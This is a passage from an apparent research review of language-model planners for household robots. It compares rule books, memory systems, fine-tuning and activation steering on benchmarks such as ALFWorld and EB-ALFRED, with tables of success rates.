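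*PAIR* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a smart home. It tested six versions of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. None completed any of 120 household episodes, although a human operator could complete every task by remote control. The models failed even when the researchers gave them correct plans, so stating more everyday facts would not have helped these robots.

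General models that control a robot directly have similar trouble. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found that most of their failures were in grasping and that they rarely chose the wrong object. But a clumsy movement can also come from missing knowledge. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block. It may not have worked out what the arm would hit, or it may have seen the scene poorly or had too little control over the arm. According to the paper, its observations can't distinguish between these explanations.

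Companies have started to show robots doing kitchen work, but these demonstrations cannot replace trials in unfamiliar homes. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes a single-take video, at four times normal speed, of a humanoid cooking a burger and cleaning up. The household robot in *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel* (Eberhardt, 2026) is only semi-autonomous. *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoids.

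A proper test of the Reddit comment would place one robot in many homes it had never entered and compare its performance with that of the same robot controlled by people. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

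## Looking up rules and past experience while planning

Borro and colleagues could add "don't forget to turn on the faucet!" to the prompt because they had already seen the agent fail without it. Retrieval automates the choice of what to add by searching a store of rules or notes for those that fit the current task. People may have written these, or the agent may have collected them from its own earlier attempts.

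### Three levels of rules and a record of the state

*RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses both rules and past experience to plan in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. When an action fails, ALFWorld replies only "Nothing happens". An agent that tries to open a fridge from across the room may wrongly conclude from this reply that the fridge is already open, which leads to more blocked actions. Yuan and colleagues tried to break this loop with written rules and an accurate record of the home.

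The rules have three levels:

- General rules apply to any task. One is to check open surfaces before closed containers. Another is that "Nothing happens" means a precondition was not met.
- Task rules give the procedure for a type of chore. For heating, cooling and cleaning, the order is to find the object, take it, go to the right appliance, treat the object, carry it to its destination and put it down.
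- World rules describe how actions behave in ALFWorld. For example, heating something in the microwave takes one command, and the object stays in the agent's hand throughout.

The record contains the agent's location, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. Ordinary software updates the record by looking for set phrases in the simulator's replies, so the record doesn't depend on the language model's memory. It omits whether an object is hot or clean, because no later action requires that.

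Before the test, the agent worked through 140 practice tasks with the rules switched on and saved 233 notes. Of these, 157 are lessons from failed actions, and the rest are successful sequences of steps and descriptions of actions that worked as expected.

During the test, the software retrieves notes from tasks with similar goals. It drops notes made when the agent's hand was empty if the agent is now holding something, and vice versa. For example, a note about fetching a mug doesn't help an agent whose hand is already full. The software also deletes notes that contradict a rule and adds a warning to doubtful ones.

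### Heating an apple that stays in the hand

One of the paper's examples is the task "put a hot apple in fridge". By the seventh step, the agent has taken an apple from the countertop, walked to the microwave and opened it. The record should then contain:

```
location: microwave 1
holding:  apple 1
open:     microwave 1
```

In a real kitchen, the next step would be to put the apple in the microwave. The world rule forbids this, so the agent gives the command "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" with the apple still in its hand. It then goes to the fridge, opens it and puts the apple inside, finishing in ten steps.

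The opening steps went less well. The agent tried to open the fridge from the middle of the room and got the reply "Nothing happens". It concluded that the fridge was already open, tried to take an apple from it, got the same reply and concluded that there was no apple inside. It later found that the fridge was closed. The prompt included the rule about what "Nothing happens" means, but RPMS doesn't check the model's chosen action against the rules, so the model can ignore them. The agent recovered because there were apples on the countertop, which the rules list as a likely place for food.

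Memory played no part in this example because the store had no notes for a similar task.

### What the rules and the notes each added

Yuan and colleagues tested three models on 134 tasks not used for practice. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 50 steps. For comparison, they also tested the models with a plain prompt that included the same list of actions and solved example.

| Model | Plain prompt | With RPMS | Failed tasks, before and after |
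|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 59.7% | 86 and 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4% | 88.1% | 37 and 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 98.5% | 18 and 2 |

RPMS removed a larger share of failures for the stronger models (37% for Llama 8B, 57% for Llama 70B and 89% for Sonnet), although Llama 8B gained the most percentage points. Sonnet's remaining problems with ALFWorld probably came mostly from the simulator's own rules, which a few sentences can supply. Llama 8B still failed 14 of the 31 cleaning tasks even though its prompt included the right order of steps.

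To separate the effects of rules and notes, Yuan and colleagues also ran Llama 8B with only one of them. The last row gives the average score out of 100 in ScienceWorld, the simulator of school science tasks, where they used GPT-4:

| Task type (number of tasks) | Neither | Notes only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp (18) | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
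| Put an object somewhere (24) | 33.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Clean (31) | 29.0% | 38.7% | 41.9% | 54.8% |
| Cool (21) | 42.9% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Heat (23) | 30.4% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 65.2% |
| Put two objects somewhere (17) | 29.4% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| All 134 tasks | 35.8% | 41.0% | 50.7% | 59.7% |
| ScienceWorld score | 44.9 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 |

Rules alone raised the small model's success by 14.9 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.008). On heating tasks, they raised success from 30% to 52%, even though the baseline prompt already had a solved example in which an agent heats an egg while holding it. Stating what an action requires may help a small model more than showing it, although the rules also included other advice, such as where to look for food.

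The evidence that the notes help is weaker. On their own, they reduced success at examining objects from 10 of 18 tasks to 2. The rules on their own also reduced it, to 6, so bad notes cannot be the whole explanation. Results on cooling tasks also got worse when Yuan and colleagues added notes to the rules. They blame a conflict between lessons from past failures and the rules of the simulator.

Combining rules and notes without resolving conflicts gave 47.8%, worse than the rules alone. Deleting conflicting notes and adding warnings raised the figure to 59.7%, which is probably slightly too high because this was the best of four variants compared on the test tasks themselves. The significance test used a weaker variant, which solved 28 tasks that the rules alone did not and failed 25 that the rules alone solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

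Rules also changed how the agent failed. With the plain prompt, all 86 failures came from running out of steps. With RPMS, only 18 did, and the other 36 came from a wrong action that ended the episode early. A wrong action does no harm in a simulator, but in a home, a robot that quickly does the wrong thing may be worse than one that wanders without finishing the task.

### Who wrote the rules

People wrote all of RPMS's rules, which closely match the test. *StateAct* (2024) lists the same six ALFWorld task types as the table above. It describes cleaning as finding an apple, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a table, which is nearly the order in RPMS's task rule. That rule outlines a solution for the 75 test tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling. Another rule gives the order of steps for examining something under a lamp.

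The test therefore shows that a model can use a good rule book for six known types of chore, but not how it would handle a chore that nobody had foreseen. Moving to ScienceWorld required new task and world rules, such as an instruction to "focus on" the water and never on the stove, because selecting the wrong object ends the task with a score of −100. Yuan and colleagues warn that a wrong rule would cause the same mistakes repeatedly, because their software puts the rules ahead of past experience.

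Software can learn some of these rules instead. Under the rules in *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), an agent in ALFWorld can take an object only if the object is at the given location, the agent is there too, and its hand is empty. The last two conditions are also in the RPMS rule book. In the earlier *WALL-E* (2024), the rules are short programs that check an action against the current state and suggest a correction, such as picking up an object before cleaning it. Such a check could have caught the attempt to open the fridge from across the room.

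A manufacturer's manual could serve the same purpose for a real appliance. The model that kept pointing to the wrong button on the espresso machine lacked a fact about that particular machine, which the manual would probably have included. But manuals are written for adults, so they also have reporting bias and tend to leave out what adults already know. ALFWorld's appliances have no manuals, so the RPMS results don't show how well a planner would use one.

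### A note about the sink

In *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own guidance. The software keeps the last five actions and their results, records of earlier tasks, and a map of which room each object is in. After each task, a language model summarises what worked or went wrong. If the agent failed, it tries the task again to learn more, but only the first attempt counts towards its score. The tests include EB-ALFRED, a set of 300 household tasks in AI2-THOR where the planner works from images.

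One of the tasks is to rinse a lettuce and put it on the countertop. Without memory, the agent turned the faucet on and off repeatedly but never put the lettuce in the sink. This failure resembles the car wash question, because the missing condition is where an object has to be. With BrainMem, the agent had a note that the object must be in the sink before the faucet goes on, and it completed the task.

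The software gives each note a score based on how often the agent succeeded when using it. The paper's example of a note about the sink has 12 successes in 14 uses:

```
score = 0.7 × (successes / uses) + 0.3 × min(successes / 10, 1)

      = 0.7 × (12 / 14) + 0.3 × 1
      = 0.90
```

The software deletes low-scoring notes when the store gets too full. But the score doesn't show whether a note helped, since a useless note that happened to accompany easy tasks would also score well.

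BrainMem raised GPT-4o's success on EB-ALFRED from 56.3% to 75.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 64.0% to 74.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 62.3% to 75.3%. The gains were smaller on EB-Habitat, a test in another simulator, at 4 to 8 points. BrainMem also made the prompts about 40% longer.

Some of this improvement comes from guidance that people wrote. BrainMem's prompt includes a full recipe for cleaning, from putting the object in the sink to turning off the faucet. The software also warns the agent when its recent actions don't make sense, and the warning in the paper's example repeats the recipe. When Ma and colleagues removed this check, GPT-4o's success on 50 of the tasks fell from 82% to 70%. With no memory at all, GPT-4o succeeded on 64%. The agent could therefore have washed the lettuce correctly without having written the note.

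The note is also correct only for some simulators:

| Simulator | How the agent washes something |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Holds it at the sink and gives one "clean" command |
| EB-ALFRED | Puts it in the sink, then turns on the faucet |
| VirtualHome, under Borro and colleagues' rules | Holds it next to the sink with the faucet on |

A person at a real sink can wash lettuce by holding it under the tap or leaving it in the basin. But an agent that followed BrainMem's note in ALFWorld would put the lettuce down, and the "clean" command would then fail because the agent was no longer holding it.

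### When past experience makes an agent worse

Several other systems let agents learn from earlier attempts, and ALFWorld is a common test for them. The next table shows their success rates with and without memory. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable sequences of steps from successful attempts, while ExpeL collects lessons from successes and failures.

| Memory system | Model | Without memory | With memory |
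|---|---|---|---|
| Memp | GPT-4o | 42.1% | 77.9% |
| AdMem | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 63.4% |
| AWM, in AdMem's test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 47.0% |
| OCM | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.9% | 41.7% |
| AWM, in OCM's test | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.9% | 37.3% |
| ExpeL, in OCM's test | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.9% | 60.1% |
| WALL-E, in OCM's test | GPT-4.1-mini | 29.9% | 27.6% |

The rows come from separate studies with different models and conditions, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

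*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest gain. It built the agents' memory from correct solutions to training tasks, so they didn't have to learn from their own mistakes. When an agent starts a new task, the software finds the most similar solved tasks and adds them to the prompt.

With GPT-4o, general summaries of past solutions raised success to 56.4%, full step-by-step records raised it to 74.3%, and both together raised it to 77.9%. Full records include details that summaries may leave out, such as the exact form of a command. But retrieving too many records reduced success, which Fang and colleagues attribute to longer prompts and less relevant memories.

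OCM, from *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), has the agent write its experience as code about objects, which might define a container that the agent must open before taking anything out. After each task, the software runs all the code to check that the parts still work together. This check can detect code that refers to something no longer defined, but not a false belief about kitchens. OCM beat the other systems on average across three benchmarks, but ExpeL's plain-language lessons did much better in ALFWorld.

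The studies also have conflicting results on which older system is better. ExpeL did far better than AWM in OCM's ALFWorld test, but Fang and colleagues, also using ALFWorld, found that AWM did better. A developer who relied on any one of these comparisons could easily choose a poor memory system.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *AdMem* that memory can even make an agent perform worse. (This is Runzhe Wang of Princeton University, not the Wang who tested replanning.) Across 707 tasks in eight areas, the agent solved 388 without memory and 312 with the memory system AWM, a drop too large to be chance. It did worse with AWM in seven of the eight areas. Wang and colleagues point out that AWM stores a wrong lesson with the same confidence as a right one and never deletes it.

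BrainMem's results suggest the same risk. Ma and colleagues compared it with five earlier systems on four sets of tasks, using the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Two of the five averaged 25.5% and 38.3%, below the 44.0% that the same model averaged with no memory.

AdMem, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, has the agent write down what it expects before each action. A second copy of the model then compares the result with the expectation and stores a lesson. This can give credit to a good action in a failed task. Each lesson has a usefulness score v between 0 and 1, and the software also measures how similar the current situation is to the one that produced the lesson, s. It estimates the chance that the next action will succeed as:

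```
P(success) = 1 − (1 − p0) × (1 − v1 × s1) × (1 − v2 × s2) × ...
```

Here p0 is the chance that the action would have succeeded without any lessons. If p0 = 0 and v × s is 0.72 for one lesson and 0.45 for another, the estimate is 1 − 0.28 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85. After each action, the software adjusts the scores to fit the outcome, and lessons that are no longer retrieved eventually drop out.

Wang and colleagues set p0 to 0 in their experiments, so every success counts as an effect of the lessons, even for actions that the model would have got right without them. BrainMem's score has the same problem.

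AdMem solved 441 of the 707 tasks, significantly more than the agent without memory. In ALFWorld, it solved 19 more of the 134 tasks than that agent, but this gain is no longer significant after correcting for testing eight areas. In ScienceWorld, AdMem solved 51 of 90 tasks, compared with 53 without memory and 28 with AWM. The evaluation doesn't separate the effects of the scores, the deletions and the stated expectations. AdMem takes up to about twice as long per step, with three times as many calls to the model.

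As one precaution, AdMem retrieves a lesson only if the agent has the same set of permitted actions as when it learned the lesson. This would help with the sink, because an agent in ALFWorld would not see a note from EB-ALFRED about putting lettuce in the basin.

### Common sense that is wrong for this home

Common sense can also mislead a planner about a particular home. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, in which an agent in ALFWorld had to put a mug on a side table. It reasoned that mugs were most likely to be in the drawers or on the side tables and searched those. When it found none, it searched the bed, then the same places again until it ran out of steps. All three mugs were on the dining table, where it never looked.

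Chen and colleagues then let the agent ask questions. It asked where the mug was, went straight to the dining table and finished the task. Across all the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, asking raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 65% to 85%. The improvement is not surprising, because the agent could get information that the other agent lacked. A second language model, given a list of every object's location, answered the questions in place of a person. It answered only 72.5% of 40 test questions correctly.

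A stronger model made a similar mistake in September 2026. In an example from *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet used WALL-E's learned rules to try to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. It searched the fridge, countertops, cabinets and drawers, and ran out of steps after 30. It never looked in the garbage can, where the egg was. Few people would search there first, but each empty cupboard makes the remaining places more likely, as with the kettle in the London flat. The agent also had to visit the garbage can anyway to finish the task. RPMS's rules might not have helped, since they list only the fridge, countertop, dining table and cabinet as places for food.

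People's habits are harder to guess than the location of an egg, and a robot can't find them by searching. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested whether agents use what they have learned about a user. A simulated robot first carried out tasks with complete instructions, which included facts such as which cup was the user's favourite. It then got the same tasks with vaguer instructions, such as to set things up for the user's usual routine. The software added five records of earlier tasks to the prompt, always including the necessary one. Some tasks required two records.

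| Model | Complete instruction | One record needed | Two records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

In one case, a user's playtime routine involved putting toys on the bench, but the agent ignored the record and made a reasonable guess, putting them on the table in the TV room. In another, the agent also used common sense when it chose a jug and a cup for an afternoon break, and it happened to be right. A test made up only of conventional habits would therefore overstate how well an agent uses its memory.

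As in the plate-washing experiment, the agent that misplaced the toys had the relevant fact in its prompt. The evidence that it followed common sense instead comes from individual cases, so it is unclear how often this happened. Agents did well when they only had to recognise a particular object, such as a favourite cup, but badly when they had to reconstruct a routine. Some of the drop may be because a routine involves several objects and places.

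The researchers also conclude that agents cannot coordinate two records. For GPT-4o, the numbers don't clearly support this. If it succeeds at one such task 85.1% of the time, it should succeed at two in a row about 72% of the time:

```
0.851 × 0.851 = 0.72
```

It succeeded 63.9% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell to 8.3%, well below the 44% given by the same calculation, so the model had trouble using two records together.

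Adding more records made every model perform worse, even though the right one was always included, and the agents relied more on common sense as the number of records grew. Summarising the records made little difference to the two large models tested this way, but it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 63.3% to 43.3%, probably because the full records also showed the model how to carry out a task.

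A better remedy was to keep the full records but store the user's habits and belongings separately, in a profile that links each routine to its objects and places. The profile helped all the models, especially with routines. It contained only facts from earlier tasks, so the agents had probably been overlooking them among the other details in the records.

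## Training models on household procedures

A rule in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. Training changes the model itself, so a trained planner might turn on the faucet without a reminder. But training takes a lot of practice, most of it in simulators. A model can learn facts about homes from a simulator, but it can also learn rules that hold only there.

### Practice in VirtualHome

In an early attempt, *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained four open models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on experience from the VirtualHome simulator. They thought language models planned badly because the models had only read about homes.

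The experience came from two sources. A search program looked for plans that reached a goal, such as putting a fork and a plate on the table. It earned 2 points for each condition it met and lost 0.1 for each step, so it favoured short plans. Separately, characters acted at random around the home while software recorded where each object went. Xiang and colleagues turned the plans and records into four kinds of exercise: writing a plan, naming the activity a plan carries out, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object passed through.

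Fine-tuning on such a narrow set of exercises can damage a model's other abilities. To prevent this, Xiang and colleagues left the original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) alone and trained a small set of additions to them. They also penalised changes to the weights that matter most for ordinary text:

```
training minimises:  error on the household exercises
                     + λ × [sum over all weights of importance × (change in weight)²]
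```

For example, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if the weight's importance is 5, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

With the protection, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its accuracy at choosing an object related to an activity from 78% to 51%, while fine-tuning with the protection raised it to 85%. The next table shows more results for GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, with ChatGPT for comparison. The plan scores measure overlap with a human-written plan, from 0 to 100.

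| Test | GPT-J, before and after | LLaMA-13B, before and after | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for activities in the training data | 34.3 and 51.2 | 41.8 and 52.1 | 40.6 |
| Plans for new activities | 34.2 and 49.6 | 38.8 and 47.4 | 41.0 |
| List the rooms an object passed through | 33.9 and 98.7 | 38.8 and 97.0 | 59.5 |
| Say where an object was before or after a given room | 30.0% and 34.5% | 28.5% and 79.0% | 67.5% |
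| Choose an object related to an activity | 77.8% and 85.4% | 82.0% and 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Choose an object unrelated to an activity | 35.2% and 39.5% | 43.2% and 30.3% | 87.7% |

Plans for new activities improved almost as much as plans for familiar ones, so the models did more than memorise. Three people judged GPT-J's plans for 150 tasks, and the share they thought would work rose from 24.0% to 62.4% after training. However, the new activities used VirtualHome's commands, so some of the gain may come from learning how to write a VirtualHome plan.

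The last two rows are less encouraging. All four models got better at choosing a related object, but two got worse at choosing an unrelated one. Xiang and colleagues included the unrelated-object question because a model can answer the related-object question from word co-occurrence alone. The training may therefore have strengthened the link between "coffee" and "mug" more than it taught the models what mugs are for.

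State tracking also transferred unevenly. GPT-J learned to list an object's rooms almost perfectly, but it barely improved at identifying which room came before or after another, even though the list contains the answer. LLaMA-13B improved greatly at both.

### Containers that can carry water

Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used photographs of real household objects instead of a simulator. They collected 39,600 judgements from crowdworkers, and software added another 417,000 based on the type of object. The judgements covered properties such as weight, fragility and contents, and whether a person could easily carry liquid in the object across a room. They then fine-tuned InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, and tested it on new objects of the same types.

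Its accuracy at judging whether objects can carry liquid rose from 59.4% to 87.5%. A language model given only the object's type and some solved examples, without a picture, got 92.2%. The percentages fit a set of 64 questions. If so, the gap between the two models is three answers and could be chance. Either way, text was evidently enough to learn which types of container can carry liquid.

Training on images mattered much more for identifying an object's current state, because a model can't tell from general knowledge whether a particular mug has water in it. When asked what was inside a container, the text-only model scored 50.9% and the fine-tuned model 83.3%.

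Gao and colleagues also tested the model with a robot. GPT-4 wrote the plans and could ask the vision-language model about the objects on a table. Two of the ten tasks were to move aside every container that could carry or hold water. The robot completed nine tasks with the fine-tuned model and four with the original. Ten tasks are too few to be sure of the difference, but the fine-tuned model also did better in a larger test of 51 plans for real scenes. In that test, 88% of plans were correct with the fine-tuned model, 57% with the original, and 33% when GPT-4 couldn't ask about the objects.

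Some of the gains carried over to properties not included in the training. Accuracy rose from 54% to 70% for judging which of two objects is denser, and from 65% to 73% for judging which container holds more.

### Filling in the missing step

More recent work trains models to choose actions as well as answer questions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, started with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters that completed none of the tasks in EB-ALFRED, the household test in AI2-THOR. (This is Hanyang Chen of the University of Illinois, a different Chen from those in earlier sections.)

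Chen and colleagues began with 913 recorded runs of household tasks. GPT-4o added notes to each step, describing the scene, reflecting on what had happened so far and planning what to do next. The researchers also made about 48,000 exercises from other recorded plans. In most of them, the model had to fill in a hidden step, and in the rest it had to put shuffled steps in order. If the hidden step is turning on the faucet, the model practices a step that a planner might otherwise leave out. Some versions of the training also used 10,000 general reasoning questions.

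The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded choices more likely. The model earned rewards for finishing a task and for meeting each condition along the way. It lost points for impossible actions, such as picking something up while holding another object.

Chen and colleagues trained on three kinds of instruction and held out two others, which test common sense and spatial awareness. The table gives success rates after both stages:

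| Training material before reinforcement learning | Kinds of instruction used in training | New kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded runs | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| Recorded runs with notes | 66.7% | 49.0% |
| Recorded runs and exercises | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Recorded runs with notes, and exercises | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The notes and exercises made little difference on familiar kinds of instruction, but together they raised success on new kinds from 36% to 60%. With about 100 tasks of the new kinds, this gain is too large to be chance, though some of the smaller differences could be. Training a small model on why each step is necessary, as well as which step comes next, seems to help it with unfamiliar requests.

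Across all five kinds, the model completed 65.2% of the tasks, compared with 56.8% for GPT-4o and 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lowest score was 54%, on the common-sense instructions, which was no better than GPT-4o's score and well below Claude's 66%.

### Moving a trained model to another simulator

In all these EB-ALFRED tests, the simulator and its commands stayed the same. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) also tested its model in simulators not used in training.

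RoboAgent is a single model of 3 billion parameters that breaks a chore into smaller questions. It chooses what to do next, then works out where to look for an object, whether the object is in view, what state it is in, which commands to give, and why the last command worked or failed. For example, when told to rinse "something for serving soup" and move it to the table, the agent finds a ladle, looks for a tool to rinse it with, finds the sink, puts down the ladle and opens the faucet.

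During training, the model practised matching descriptions such as "some tool for rinsing" to objects such as a sink, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. The researchers made 640,000 exercises from 6,374 training tasks. They collected another 690,000 from the model's own attempts, with corrected answers, and finished with reinforcement learning.

The next table compares success in EB-ALFRED, which uses the same simulator as the training, with success in EB-Habitat, which has different objects, commands and kinds of task:

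| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| REBP, trained on ALFRED | 35.6% | 20.0% |
| RoboGPT-R1, trained on ALFRED | 55.3% | 22.0% |
| RoboAgent, trained on ALFRED | 67.0% | 22.3% |

The three trained models differ by up to 31 percentage points in EB-ALFRED but by only about 2 in EB-Habitat. Almost none of RoboAgent's large advantage over REBP in EB-ALFRED carried over to EB-Habitat. If the training had mainly taught facts about homes, more of it should have carried over, because sinks and fridges have the same purposes in both simulators.

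The table leaves out the untrained version of the same model, which may have scored close to zero in EB-Habitat, so training may still have taught something useful. The drop could also come from unfamiliar commands. In a third simulator, VirtualHome, RoboAgent met 22.1% of the individual goals, compared with 10.4% for a much larger open model and 37.4% for GPT-4.

RoboAgent was trained on images, but when Xu and colleagues tested it in the text version of ALFWorld without further training, it still completed 94.0% of tasks in new rooms. This was a much easier transfer than the one to Habitat because RoboAgent's training already included ALFWorld's commands.

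RoboAgent's weakest score on EB-ALFRED was also on the common-sense instructions, at 48%, compared with 80% on long tasks. Both small models were therefore weakest on common sense, even though their overall scores matched those of much larger models.

Training on broader robot data does not guarantee good household planning. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, two general models for robots, RoboBrain 2.0 and Vlaser, scored 14.0% and 50.0% on EB-ALFRED.

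### An agent that learned only from transcripts

If a simulator's tasks required general knowledge of homes, a model without that knowledge should fail them. In *ZeroHero* (November 2026), Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues came close to testing this by training tiny language models from scratch, with no books or web pages in the training data.

In the household part of the study, the agent gets an ALFWorld request with something missing, such as the destination, the number of objects, or whether to heat or clean them. It can ask up to eight questions, which another language model answers. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, first carried out the tasks as the expert model. The tiny agents learned to imitate its successful runs, using training sets of up to 5,224 runs. One agent then improved through reinforcement learning.

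The test used 134 tasks that were not in the training data. After reinforcement learning, an agent with 5 million parameters completed 74.4% of them on average over three training runs. The expert completed 67.9%. The difference of about nine tasks could be chance, but the agent at least matched a model thousands of times its size. The agent had completed 93.3% of the 60 tasks used to monitor its training, so its skill carried over only partly to the test.

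This result is useful to anyone who needs a cheap specialised agent, but it also shows that ALFWorld scores are weak evidence of everyday knowledge. The agent's training included no text about real sinks. It probably picked up some of the expert's common sense indirectly, for example from where the expert first looked for a mug. The prompt also listed every permitted command, so the agent never had to work out which actions were possible.

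Specialised training can beat the newest general models in one environment. Another agent from Sorokin and colleagues, with 12.6 million parameters, averaged 18.5 of the 22 achievements in the survival game Crafter, compared with 16.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Sorokin's agent worked from images and needed 50 million practice decisions, while Astra worked from text without such practice.

### Predicting what the simulator will reply

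Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict a text simulator's reply to an action and whether the task is complete. (This is Yixia Li of the Southern University of Science and Technology, a different Li from those in earlier sections.) The model receives the history and the latest action, such as opening a drawer. For ALFWorld, it also receives a full description of the starting state, so it doesn't have to guess what is in a closed drawer.

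A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 40,000 GPT-4o runs in ALFWorld, including failed ones. It then predicted 99.9% of ALFWorld's replies exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, predicted 64.7%, or 77.0% with three examples in its prompt. In ScienceWorld, the trained model scored 98.6% and Claude with examples scored 73.1%.

The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because a prediction counts only if it matches the simulator's reply exactly. A model that correctly predicts that the drawer opens is marked wrong if it uses different words. Even so, training clearly taught the simulator's behaviour better than three examples did.

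The model's predictions also stayed reliable over whole tasks. Li and colleagues had seven agents work in the predicted ALFWorld, then replayed their actions in the real one. The replayed actions completed 59.2% of tasks on average, compared with 61.5% when the agents worked in the real ALFWorld. Success rates also stayed close to those in the real ALFWorld for new layouts and new types of room, so the model had not just memorised rooms. But ALFWorld's rules are the same in every room, so this test cannot show whether the model learned anything that holds outside ALFWorld.

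Agents in ALFWorld heat food without letting go of it, so an agent that masters the simulator learns something false about real kitchens. Li and colleagues found that agents had higher success rates in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld if they practised predicting the simulator's replies before learning to act. They attribute this partly to fewer failures from "incorrect commonsense priors", meaning everyday assumptions that don't hold in the simulator. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from replacing knowledge of real homes with the simulator's rules.

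A prediction model could flag actions that will fail before a planner takes them, but only if the simulator reports the consequences. It would not learn from ALFWorld that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. Its training data also needs to include mistakes. In ScienceWorld, a model trained only on GPT-4o's runs poorly predicted the results of actions by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and adding runs by other agents improved it. A planner trained only on good runs would have no examples of what happens when the faucet stays off.

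Li and colleagues also trained one model on several text environments at once. With 1,000 runs from each, it predicted better in most of them than models trained on a single environment. This suggests that the environments share useful patterns, though the model was tested only on environments it had been trained on.

### Steering the model's internal activity

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for changing how a model behaves without retraining it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a suitable list of numbers to them can push the model towards a certain kind of behaviour.

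To find a suitable list, the researchers have the model try each practice task 16 times. Software compares the activations from successful and failed runs. Within failed runs, it can also compare useful steps with steps that repeat a command or cause an error. For a new task, it finds the eight most similar practice tasks, extracts the main direction in which good and bad activations differ, and adds this direction while the model is writing:

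```
new activations = old activations + α × steering direction
```

The number α sets the strength, and the software lowers it if the steering would change the model's next word too much.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with AWM, which adds written workflows from past runs to the prompt. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld:

| Help | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
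| Steering | 31.3% | 40.3% | 56.7% |
| Written workflow | 32.8% | 53.0% | 62.7% |
| Both | 38.8% | 61.2% | 66.4% |

Steering helped all three models, but written workflows helped more. Combining them worked best, though for Qwen3-8B the combination solved only about five more of the 134 tasks than the workflow alone. Workflows do not always help, since AWM did not improve Claude Haiku 4.5's performance in ALFWorld.

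Zhao and colleagues illustrate the weakness of written workflows with the task of putting two CDs in a safe. The agent had a workflow for moving several objects. It picked up the first CD, went to another desk and tried to take the second, but the simulator rejected the action because the agent's hands were full. The agent then wrote that it had taken the second CD, went to the safe, and repeatedly tried to put away a CD it wasn't holding.

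A steered agent without the workflow made the same first mistake of planning to carry both CDs to the safe, but after putting in the first one, it identified that it still had to fetch the second.

The researchers call the first agent's problem a "text-action disconnect", meaning it understood the instructions but didn't follow them. A simpler explanation is poor state tracking, because the agent was wrong about what it was holding. A record like the one in RPMS would have corrected this error. The example is a single pair of runs, so it can't show how often steering prevents such loops.

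Steering seems to change habits more than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found a pattern of activity that another language model labelled as declaring the task complete too early. It was active in 40% of steps in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. The steering they examined suppressed this pattern and strengthened patterns linked to systematic searching. All the steering directions came from the model's own attempts, so steering is unlikely to add facts the model never learned. Its gains support the idea that models often have the knowledge they need but use it unreliably.

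### Training compared with stating the rules

The most direct comparison between training and written rules sets separate ALFWorld studies side by side. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 134 tasks, probably the same ones, but the prompts and other conditions differed. BPO, one of the methods Xu and colleagues compared, trains a model on its own attempts. The rules and notes come from RPMS.

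| Model | Help | Success in ALFWorld |
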